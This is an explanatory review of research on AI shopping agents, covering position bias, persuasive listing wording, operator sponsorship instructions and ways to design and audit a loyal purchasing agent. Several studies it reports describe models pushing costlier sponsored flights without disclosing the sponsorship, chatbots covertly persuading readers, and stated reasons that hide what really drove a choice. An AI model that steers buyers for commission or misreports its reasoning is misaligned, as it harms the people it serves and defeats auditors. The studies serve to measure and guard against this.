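With all three models, moving a product to the top row helped it more than cutting its price by 10%. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller in the top row could charge roughly twice as much and still sell as often. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose more often from the middle two.

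The agents were less likely to choose a product with a Sponsored tag, but sellers pay for sponsored listings mainly to get a better position, which can outweigh the tag's effect. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 10% of the time would be chosen about 25% of the time if it moved to the top row and gained the tag.

Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made no significant difference to position bias in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and weakened but did not eliminate it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias also persisted when agents received the products as a ranked text list with no page layout. Adding an instruction to prioritize price had a much larger effect on how agents weighed price. GPT-4.1's price coefficient went from −1.6 to −9.2, though some position bias remained. Operators can apparently change an agent's priorities more easily than they can remove a bias.

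Newer models still have this problem. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as stand-ins for human consumers and found position effects far larger than those measured in people.

### Default tastes

In its main prompt, ACES told the agent that the user hadn't specified any requirements and asked it to choose for a typical person. Without a customer profile, many of the results measure the agent's default preferences, not disloyalty. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. None of them was wrong, because there was no particular customer the watch could be unsuitable for.

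ACES also can't detect steering by the operator. If a company had accepted a fee to train its model to prefer Fitbit, the results would look the same as if the model had picked up the preference from product reviews.

The agents chose without a profile because the prompt told them to. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) let models answer that they had too little information, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always gave that answer when they had no customer request. A broker who knows nothing about a customer should do the same. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the study's reference product 45% of the time when it received the customer's real request and 13% of the time when it received someone else's. So it used what it knew about the customer, though it often declined to choose or chose another product.

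How much an AI purchasing agent spends by default can depend on the model it uses. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels and estimated a similar logit model for each. On the two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 picked rooms that cost an average of $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini picked rooms that cost $393. Results also varied within the same model family. At a price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4's choices implied that one extra point of guest rating, out of ten, was worth $107. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, the figures were $222 and $500. An operator that switched to the smallest model to save on computing could unintentionally start booking more expensive hotels.

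Five of the 28 models, all small, picked whichever hotel was listed first 88% to 100% of the time. Kireyev excluded them from the preference estimates because a model that always picks the first option has no measurable preference between price and quality.

An update can also change which products an agent chooses. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favored products in the bottom row, but the official version favored those in the top row. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although neither the watch nor its competitors had changed.

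### What sellers can change

If agents respond predictably to what is on a page, sellers have a reason to rewrite it. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve the product's listing without inventing features. They then reran the same 200 trials with only the text changed. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

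Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a quarter produced large gains. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 when its new title put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front. The same title gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment detects exploitation by sellers in the sense that it measures how much a seller can influence the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the buyer was worse off, since a clearer title might help an agent find a good product.

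In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in a realistic online shop. They sometimes added a claim under one product's title that the agent couldn't check, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from Wirecutter, a review site. Thirty people also made 1,500 of the same choices. On average, the added claims changed people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. For some agents, the effects exceeded 90 points.

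A large response isn't always a mistake, though Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. If two products are alike, an agent should buy the cheaper one every time, and the people in the comparison may have responded less because they weren't paying much attention. The response to product order is harder to defend, as is a strong response to an unverified "best seller" line, which any seller can write.

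Counting how often an agent picks a product can hide how strongly a claim in the listing affects its choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) instead measures how much more an agent will pay for a product with the claim. Suppose an agent must choose between two matched pairs of $100 headphones, and one listing says "chosen by over 10,000 customers". If the agent nearly always picks that pair, the researchers raise its price until the agent picks it only half the time. If that happens at $115, the claim is worth 15% of the original price. In their tests, agents chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording when prices were equal, but the value of the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

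A popularity claim may contain useful information if it is true, but one of the wording changes that most increased what agents would pay added no information. Agents would pay substantially more for a product whose listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it than for one whose listing said that 1 in 10 returns it. Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, including GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

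In tests on skincare products, Chu and Hou (2026) found in *Incumbent Advantage* that models always recommended well-known brands when every product had the same specifications. A lesser-known brand could overcome this with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher. Marketing language that appealed to authority, including fabricated clinical evidence, had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 rating points. When every brand used the same tactics, each brand's gain almost disappeared, but a brand that held out while the others used them got no recommendations. British insurers faced similar pressure on comparison sites.

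Agents can also favor a seller for reasons unrelated to wording. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market, agents strongly favored the first proposal they received. According to Kireyev, this gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. A seller who benefits may simply be quick to reply, so the result is evidence of an error by a loyal agent, which sellers could learn to exploit.

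Giving an agent a detailed customer profile can also help the seller. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer's agent a written description of its customer and had it talk to a seller. The seller could estimate almost exactly how much the customer was willing to pay from the conversation alone. An agent needs to know a customer's circumstances to judge what suits them, but a seller who learns the same facts can charge more. They argue that better prompts can't stop agents from revealing this information, and that designers will have to trade some personalization for privacy.

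### Tests of newer models

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, in nine simulated marketplaces. Each request had one best answer, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. Every task came in two versions with the same request, products and prices. One version presented the products neutrally. The other promoted products that were not the best answer, using eight common sales techniques that included sponsored placement, countdowns, preselected extras and fees that appeared only late in the purchase.

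Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques. Loyal agents therefore got 21.4% of purchases wrong when nobody was trying to influence them, and the sales techniques accounted for the further drop of 61.3 percentage points. The experiment can't measure steering by the agent's operator, because the pressure came from the marketplace. If one company ran both, pressure from the marketplace would also be steering by the operator.

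These rates are probably worse than they would be in real shops, because real marketplaces sometimes promote the best product and the test counted a close second as a failure. But the drop is hard to attribute to anything other than presentation, since that is the only difference within a matched pair.

More capable models did better. In the general-retail tasks that used sales techniques, GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with more. In a larger shop, with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results, it found the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version but never in 50 attempts in the version with sales techniques. In each of those attempts, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements. A broker who considered so few of the available options would struggle to satisfy Regulation Best Interest.

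Li and colleagues traced the failures to particular habits. Before they moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, 45 of 60 agents looked at it and none bought it. Afterwards, all 60 looked at it and 48 bought it. Position therefore changed how agents judged the product as well as whether they saw it. When the required version of a product cost more than the price in the search results, GPT-5.6-Terra bought that product in 35 of 60 trials, though it wasn't the best choice. The agent that ignored the phone contract's exit fees made much the same mistake.

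Agents also failed in a way that no seller had caused. When a user asked for a light laptop with long battery life, agents usually bought the laptop they had seen that was best on whichever quality the user mentioned first, even though the user hadn't said that quality mattered more.

Li and colleagues required the agent to follow a fixed procedure in which it pinned down the user's objective before browsing and verified its decision before buying. In the shop with 2,112 products, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of best purchases from 0% to 80%. But the procedure depends on a model that can carry it out, since Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2% with it on a set of standard tasks.

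### When the operator gives the instructions

To detect steering by the operator, researchers have to write the operator's instructions themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told each of 23 models that it worked for a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the model to favor those airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

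Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a user asked for a particular unsponsored flight, models often suggested a sponsored one as well, usually without disclosing the sponsorship.

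*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that Wu and colleagues treat the lowest price as the best choice. A rich traveler might reasonably pay more for a better airline, but the researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random, so quality can't explain why models favored them. The article's stronger objection is that the models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that an operator could steer them, not that any operator does.

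Yet the models didn't always follow instructions. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight was often above 90%. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often even when told to serve only the company. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will put the customer first just because its instructions say to.

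Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1%, 10% and 20%, much like the loyalty test for human advisers. Many models responded little or inconsistently to the rate, partly because they already recommended the sponsored flight so often. A test comparing 10% and 20% commissions could therefore miss heavy steering. It is safer to compare an agent that has sponsorship instructions with one that has none.

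Users can partly protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with this request added, and the share of sponsored recommendations across ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. But users have to know to ask, and people delegate shopping largely to avoid making comparisons. The researchers also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and they don't expect price comparison to solve that problem.

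### Did shoppers notice?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people can be steered. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if sponsorship had no effect.

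| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of readers who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and only 14.6% did when it hid its intent to persuade. Those who noticed could usually name a sponsored book. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce sponsored choices, which is evidence against rules that rely on disclosure.

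The chatbots persuaded people partly by running down the alternatives. They wrote much less about unsponsored books and attached more caveats to them. Conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, though that doesn't prove the caveats caused it. A comparison like this can mislead even if every sentence about the sponsored book is true. Montana's law against twisting covers this tactic by banning incomplete comparisons.

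It is less clear that the readers were harmed. After choosing, each reader could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and those steered to a sponsored book were about as likely to keep it as other readers were to keep theirs. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But only about a third of readers in each group kept the book, and people who have just been persuaded would be expected to like what they chose. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their books fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) argues more generally that a model's selection does not measure how much the buyer benefits.

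The catalog also limited the possible harm, because its books came from readers' lists of the best of the past two decades and cost $7.40 on average. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the same persuasion would work for electronics or financial products, where a bad choice costs far more.

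## How could suitability be written into an agent's objective?

Allouah and colleagues found that the latest models they tested as shopping agents made almost no errors when told to stay within a budget or to buy a particular color or brand. But the household in the phone example got a bad contract because it named only one of the things it cared about. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily harmful behavior. An agent's objective therefore has to cover the buyer's whole situation, as a financial adviser's duties do.

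Benthall and Shekman propose six questions for designing an AI system whose operator owes its users loyalty and care. In what context does the system work? Whom does it serve? How will the designer assess those people's interests? How will the designer combine those interests if they conflict? Does the system's behavior match them? How careful must the system be?

A purchasing agent should serve the buyer, but members of the same household can have conflicting interests. In the phone example, both adults would share the saving, but only one would lose the signal. Benthall and Shekman suggest borrowing the duty of impartiality from trust law, under which a trustee may treat beneficiaries unequally, but not out of favoritism or self-interest. An agent that consulted only the adult who typed the request might never learn about the lost signal.

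### Six steps

*Agentic AI and consumers* (UK Competition and Markets Authority, 2026) describes agents that could watch continuously for good deals and act within clearly defined preferences and constraints, but it doesn't specify how an agent should weigh them. No regulator has published a full procedure for this, so the one in the table below is new, built from existing rules. The last column shows which parts regulators have published and which are new.

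| Step | What the agent does | Published or new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profile | Learns the buyer's needs, means and ability to bear a loss, and asks about gaps that could change the choice | Published for brokers in FINRA's suitability rule; the test for which gaps matter is new |
| 2. Requirements | Discards options that lack something the buyer must have | Published in SEC staff guidance, which has brokers remove investments that don't fit the profile |
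| 3. Alternatives | Compares the remaining options with keeping the current product, waiting, or buying nothing | Comparing alternatives is published; always including these three is new |
| 4. Value | Subtracts all expected costs from expected benefits over the time the buyer will use the product | The factors are published; adding them up in money is new |
| 5. Replacement | Replaces a product only if the gain exceeds the switching costs by a margin | The comparison is published in Europe's rule on switching investments; the margin is new |
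| 6. Loyalty | Gives the operator's revenue no weight | New, and stricter than Regulation Best Interest |

Steps 3 to 6 fit into one formula:

Net gain(*j*) = [*B*(*j*) − *C*(*j*)] − [*B*(0) − *C*(0)] − *S*(*j*) + *w* × *R*(*j*), with *w* = 0

The agent picks the option with the highest net gain, and acts only if that gain is greater than *m*. The symbols mean:

- *j* is an option that has passed step 2, and 0 is keeping the current product. If the buyer has no current product, 0 is buying nothing.
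- *B* is the expected benefit to this buyer over the chosen period, in money.
- *C* is every expected cost over the same period, including the price, fees, and losses that the product leaves the buyer to pay.
- *S* is the one-off cost of switching, such as exit fees, set-up effort and lapsed benefits.
- *R* is what the operator earns if the buyer chooses *j*, and *w* is the weight it gets.
- *m* is the margin, which allows for errors in the estimates.

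The language model can estimate the inputs, and ordinary code can then apply the formula the same way every time.

The hardest input to specify is *B*, because many benefits have no price. The household could require a good signal in the room where one adult works, so that step 2 removes the $85 contract. Or it could tell the agent how much extra it would pay each month for a better signal. A requirement is easier to state, but a buyer with ten requirements may find that no product meets them all.

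### A home insurance example

Suppose a household pays £360 a year for home insurance and a rival offers a policy for £290. The rival's excess is £250 higher, and its policy doesn't cover accidental damage, such as paint spilled on a carpet. Each year the household has a 5% chance of an ordinary claim and a 4% chance of accidental damage costing £900, of which the current policy would pay £650. The current policy has a full year to run. Leaving it early costs £40, and the insurer would refund the unused premium.

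| | Current policy | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | £360 | £290 |
| Higher excess: 5% × £250 | – | £12.50 |
| Lost accidental-damage cover: 4% × £650 | – | £26 |
| Comparable yearly cost | £360 | £328.50 |
| Fee for leaving early | – | £40 |
| First-year cost if the household switches now | £360 | £368.50 |

An agent that looked only at the premium and the exit fee would switch, expecting to save £30 in the first year. With the lost cover included, the household would lose £8.50 that year by switching now. If it waits until renewal to switch, it pays no exit fee and gains £31.50 a year.

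The agent has to include waiting among its options to get this right. Over two years, switching now beats keeping the current policy by £23, which is two years' gain less the fee. Waiting a year and then switching gains £31.50. Waiting is £8.50 better than switching now however long the period, if prices don't change.

The household would probably never notice a mistake. In about 91% of years it would make neither kind of claim and would see only the lower premium.

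### A household that can't pay £900

The formula uses averages, which can hide a loss that a household can't afford. The FCA's suitability rules for investments include a separate test of whether the client could financially bear the risk.

Suppose the household has £300 in savings. After an accident, it would have to pay £250 under its current policy and £900 under the rival's. It may be right to keep its current policy, even though doing so costs £31.50 a year more on average.

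An agent could handle this by requiring that no single accident cost the household more than its savings. Step 2 would then discard the rival's policy. Alternatively, the agent could estimate the further harm an unaffordable bill would cause, such as interest on an expensive loan or a missed rent payment, and add it to *C*. With a 4% chance of an accident, staying is better if that harm exceeds £787.50, because 4% of £787.50 is £31.50.

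The requirement is safer, since few people could put a price on missing the rent. But it would also reject a policy that saved £300 a year, even though after three years without an accident the household could have set aside enough to pay the bill.

### How sure does the agent need to be?

Nobody knows the 5% and 4% exactly, but the agent can check how much they matter. If the household waits for renewal, the rival's policy remains the better choice until the chance of accidental damage reaches almost 9%, so a rough estimate is enough. Switching now is a closer decision, because it would be worthwhile if the chance were below about 2.7%.

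Errors do more damage when an agent compares many offers. Suppose 50 policies are equally good and the agent's estimate of each one is typically off by £20. If the errors follow a bell curve, the policy that looks best will seem about £45 better than it is, because it is the one the agent overestimated most. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The margin should therefore grow with the number of options and the size of the typical error. With a single rival, a margin of £20 is reasonable, so the household should switch at renewal for a gain of £31.50. If the rival had come top of 50 policies, the same gain would be unconvincing.

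A wide margin also keeps the household from real savings. An insurer that knew the margin could raise its price each year by slightly less than that. The agent could guard against this by adding up the increases since the household first chose the policy. Better estimates would help more than a wider margin.

### Which questions are worth asking?

The agent can get some facts that could change its choice only from the buyer, but each question takes up the buyer's time. FINRA already lets brokers scale their paperwork to the risk. A broker generally doesn't have to write down the reasons for recommending shares in a large, established company, but may have to for something complex or risky.

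Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a similar principle to questions, using a standard idea from decision theory:

Value of a question = expected result if the agent decides after hearing the answer − expected result if it decides now

The agent asks only if this value is greater than the cost of asking. For the home insurance, suppose the 4% chance of accidental damage is an average of 2% for the four in five households without toddlers and 12% for the rest. An agent that doesn't ask switches every household at renewal, for an average gain of £31.50. An agent that asks switches only the households without toddlers, which gain £44.50 each, and this raises the average gain across all households to £35.60. The question is therefore worth £4.10, which justifies one quick question but not a long questionnaire.

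Asking whether the household could pay an unexpected £900 bill is worth more. Suppose a quarter of households couldn't, and an accident would then cause them £2,000 of further harm. Those households would lose £48.50 a year by switching, so the question is worth a quarter of that, about £12, and the agent should ask it first. When buying a £25 kettle, the agent would have hardly any questions worth interrupting the household for.

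Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and vague shopping requests. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. When a correct answer was worth ten times as much, the agent kept asking for several rounds after a method based on confidence alone would have stopped. The rule works less well when each question carries a large penalty. At the highest penalty tested in the guessing game, the agent using the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The rule also depends on the model's probability estimates, which were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

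Other designs use simpler limits. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a shopping agent rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action, and ask for details when that uncertainty is too high. The separation is useful because an agent can be sure which button to click without knowing what the buyer wants. But a fixed threshold is the same for a kettle as for an insurance policy. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times agents can interrupt the shopper and judges their purchases against all of the shopper's preferences, including unstated ones.

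### Missing the questions that matter

Current models are poor at working out which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which another party knew facts that were missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that only sounded important.

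The models could plan well enough when they had the information. Between 5% and 28% of their first plans were unworkable when the models were given every fact at the start, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask. The test was harder than many real conversations because the other party answered only specific questions. A broker can ask whether there is anything else to know, which FINRA recommends but doesn't require.

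Tang and colleagues also define precisely when a fact is worth asking about. They take the choice that is safest when the agent doesn't know the fact, and calculate the most it could lose compared with the best choice. If that loss is zero, the same choice is best either way and the agent needn't ask. For example, a flat roof that adds £50 to both insurance quotes affects the household's budget but not which policy it should buy.

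An agent can't count on the buyer to correct it later, either. In sessions with 19 people, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have fixed it. Simulated users, which researchers often use in place of people, left it out only 7% of the time, so tests with them may overstate how well agents recover from mistakes.

An agent that doesn't ask the buyer has to make assumptions, often without saying so. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, the models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if it held one item and the other held 20, and they seldom said that this was an assumption. An agent with the same habit would respond to a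 request for "a low premium and good cover" by buying the policy with the lowest premium, however poor the cover.

Letting models answer that they lacked information helped with some questions, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sometimes give that answer when it had enough information.

### Asking buyers or watching them

An agent can also infer what people want from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this method with written instructions. Its 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. The instructions were only as informative as two earlier choices.

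The problem seems to be that people struggle to put their preferences into words, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices. About half of the participants were easier to predict from their choices, and a quarter from their instructions. When asked to pick between the two agents, participants did no better than chance at identifying the more accurate one. The results are relevant to insurance, which is also a choice about risk, but a real policy has many more features than a lottery.

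An agent can predict what people will choose and still fail to serve their interests. Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary because they can't act in their own best interest. An agent that learned from the Medicare buyers who focused on premiums would repeat their mistake. People can also behave the same way for different reasons. A household that always buys the cheapest insurance may be short of money, comfortable with risk, or unaware of what the policy leaves out, and each calls for different advice.

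Stated preferences also have problems. People answer differently depending on whether a question mentions a gain or a loss, and they may not have a preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation.

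Saracay and colleagues then tested five models on simulated shoppers who learned in the same way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a shopper's full preferences from the start, it found the right product 94.3% of the time. When it had to draw them out in a five-turn conversation, the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% for any type of product in these conversations. Someone who has never heard of an insurance excess can't say how high a one they would accept, so an agent would do better to ask, "If you spilled paint on the carpet, could you pay £900 to replace it?"

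The best approach is probably to combine methods of learning a user's preferences. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model makes an initial guess at how a user trades off features, such as how much they would pay for each, and a statistical model updates the guess as the user makes real choices. Having the language model predict the choices directly was never significantly better than this combination and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. *Shopping Companion* (2026) tests an agent that infers preferences from past conversations and lets the user correct them before it shops.

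That correction matters because a detailed inference can become paternalistic. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which infers people's motives from what they do, warns that AI systems often present subjective judgments as authoritative. An agent could reasonably infer from old orders that a buyer likes blue towels, but it should not infer that the buyer can afford to lose £900.

When an agent has no information from the buyer, it needs a default. Benthall and Shekman suggest using legal standards based on what a reasonable person would want, such as the prudent investor rule for people who manage trusts. A default for insurance might be to avoid any loss larger than the household's savings. A default ignores individual differences, so the buyer should be able to change it.

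### "Just get me the cheapest"

Some buyers will ask for the cheapest option. Benthall and Shekman describe two legal views of loyalty that apply here, an obedience model in which the agent follows directions and a best-interests model in which it uses its own judgment on the person's behalf. They prefer the best-interests model for AI because instructions to a complex system are never complete.

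An instruction to buy the "cheapest" option, for example, is incomplete. In the insurance example, the rival policy has the lowest premium, but keeping the current policy costs less in the first year. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveler didn't choose the layover, because no one had mentioned it when they gave the instruction.

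A buyer who has heard about the drawback and still wants the cheapest option resembles what British financial rules call an "insistent client". The FCA uses the term for a client who receives a firm's personal recommendation but decides on a different transaction. Its guidance explains how the firm can deal with such a client and still meet its duties on best interests, suitability and record-keeping.

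A purchasing agent could do much the same. It would recommend staying until renewal, explain that the £290 policy does not cover any accidental damage, and then buy whatever the household chose. One clear warning is enough for an insurance policy, and small purchases such as a kettle rarely need one. The buyer's decision should be final unless it would break the law. An agent should refuse, for example, to arrange car insurance below the legal minimum. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the same exception to an agent's loyalty.

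A sensible order of priority is what the buyer decides after hearing the drawbacks, then what they have said they want, then what the agent infers from their behavior, and finally the default. Operators need to build this order in because models differ in which of these they follow. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, when written instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions.

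The agent also shouldn't turn one instruction into a permanent rule. A buyer who asked for the cheapest kettle hasn't said what insurance they want, and one who wanted the cheapest insurance last year may have had a baby since. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that making the final choice doesn't necessarily give people control over what an assistant does, and examines whether they can revise an earlier direction.

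### Why the operator's revenue gets no weight

Even a small weight on revenue can change the result. Suppose the rival insurer pays the operator £60 for each new customer. Switching would leave the household £8.50 worse off, but if *w* were 0.2, the commission would add £12 to the score and make switching look £3.50 better than staying. If we ignore the margin, any *w* above about 0.14 would reverse the decision.

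Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company has a conflict of loyalty whenever engagement, retention or satisfaction figures shape how its assistant treats users, even if no user is harmed. Lange draws on fiduciary law, which requires someone with a conflict to eliminate it, neutralize it or stop acting. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also accepts adequate disclosure as a remedy. A zero weight is one way to neutralize the conflict. The operator can still collect the £60, but it can't affect which policy the agent recommends.

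Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker's pay can still decide between equally good products. If an agent's objective gave the operator's fee zero weight, the operator would need another way to break ties, such as choosing the lower price or keeping the current product. If a merchant raises its price to cover the operator's fee, the increase counts against that merchant as part of *C*.

Writing *w* = 0 into the agent's instructions may not be enough. In the flight-booking experiment, GPT-5.1 kept recommending sponsored flights even when told to serve only the customer. Withholding the fees from the model would be safer. The operator could still favor its partners by leaving their competitors off the list, generously estimating the benefits of the partners' products, or releasing whichever version of the agent earned it the most money. The formula would look the same in each case, so an auditor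 would have to test what the agent buys.

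## How could a purchasing agent be audited?

An auditor can examine a purchasing agent much as financial regulators examine a broker, by looking at a single recommendation, a customer's transactions over a year, and the firm's system as a whole. Software makes some of this easier, because an agent can log every purchase at almost no cost and an auditor can give it the same request thousands of times. But the reasons the agent logs for its purchases may be false, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

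### A record of each purchase

FINRA expects more paperwork from brokers for riskier products, so a simple recommendation may leave no written record. But it warns that its examiners will worry more about an undocumented recommendation if the reason for it isn't obvious, and that paperwork doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable.

This approach saves brokers time on simple products. An agent's software can save a record automatically, so every purchase should have one. The risk should determine how detailed the record is and how long the operator keeps it. For a kettle, it would be enough to record the options, the prices and any payment to the operator. The record for the home insurance in the previous section might look like this if the household has no toddlers and should switch at renewal.

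| Part of the record | Home insurance example |
|---|---|
| Customer profile | Could pay a £900 bill (household's answer); no toddlers (household's answer); not planning to move (agent's assumption) |
| Options | Keep the current policy, switch now, or switch at renewal; 12 other policies, with the reason for rejecting each; two insurers whose sites blocked the agent |
| Estimated result | £44.50 a year better off after switching at renewal |
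| Payments to the operator | £60 from the rival insurer; nothing from the current one |
| Stated reason | The lower premium outweighs the higher excess and the lost accidental-damage cover |
| Approval | The screen the household saw, and its answer |
| System | Versions of the model, instructions and fee list; reasoning setting |

The software should lock the profile before the purchase. Otherwise an operator could adjust it afterwards to fit what the agent bought, much as Christopher Kennedy did with his customers' forms at Western.

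The record has to list the options the agent rejected, because its answer shows only a fraction of what it looked at. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI services. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to software developers retrieved an average of 37 web pages per question and cited about three.

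An auditor also needs a log of what the agent did, separate from what it told the user. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for deceptive behavior, includes a task in which a user asks an agent to move every item rated below 4.2 from an Amazon cart to a wish list. One of those items is a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. The auditor can compare the rating, the final cart and the agent's report without judging the agent's motives. Merchants' records are less useful because an agent currently signs in with the user's credentials, so its activity looks like the user's. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose credentials that identify the agent's operator and the limits of the agent's authority.

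Detailed logs create a privacy problem. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent can infer facts the user never disclosed, such as financial distress, and they want the law to limit agents to the data a task requires. A log can follow the same principle by storing the fact the agent used ("could pay £900") instead of the bank statement it came from. The operator could delete the details of a kettle purchase after the return period, but should keep an insurance record until the policy has ended and the deadline for complaints has passed. Storing less weakens an audit, because nobody can rerun a purchase exactly without everything the agent saw.

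### Why the stated reason isn't enough

An agent's stated reason for a purchase is the least reliable part of the record. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the reasoning a model writes out before answering can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time.

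A commission could likewise influence an agent without the agent acknowledging it. In flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, models that brought up a sponsored flight the user hadn't asked about failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Written reasoning can still be useful to an auditor. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. An agent's calculation of exit fees may therefore be more trustworthy than its remark that a brand seems reliable. If ordinary code does the calculation, an auditor can repeat it.

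For everything else, the best check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the choice changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed two labels in the code, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

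Suppose an agent says it chose an insurer for its claims service. The auditor can delete the service rating and rerun the purchase 30 times, then restore the rating and do the same with the £60 fee deleted. If only deleting the fee affects the choice, the fee was the real reason.

### A year of purchases

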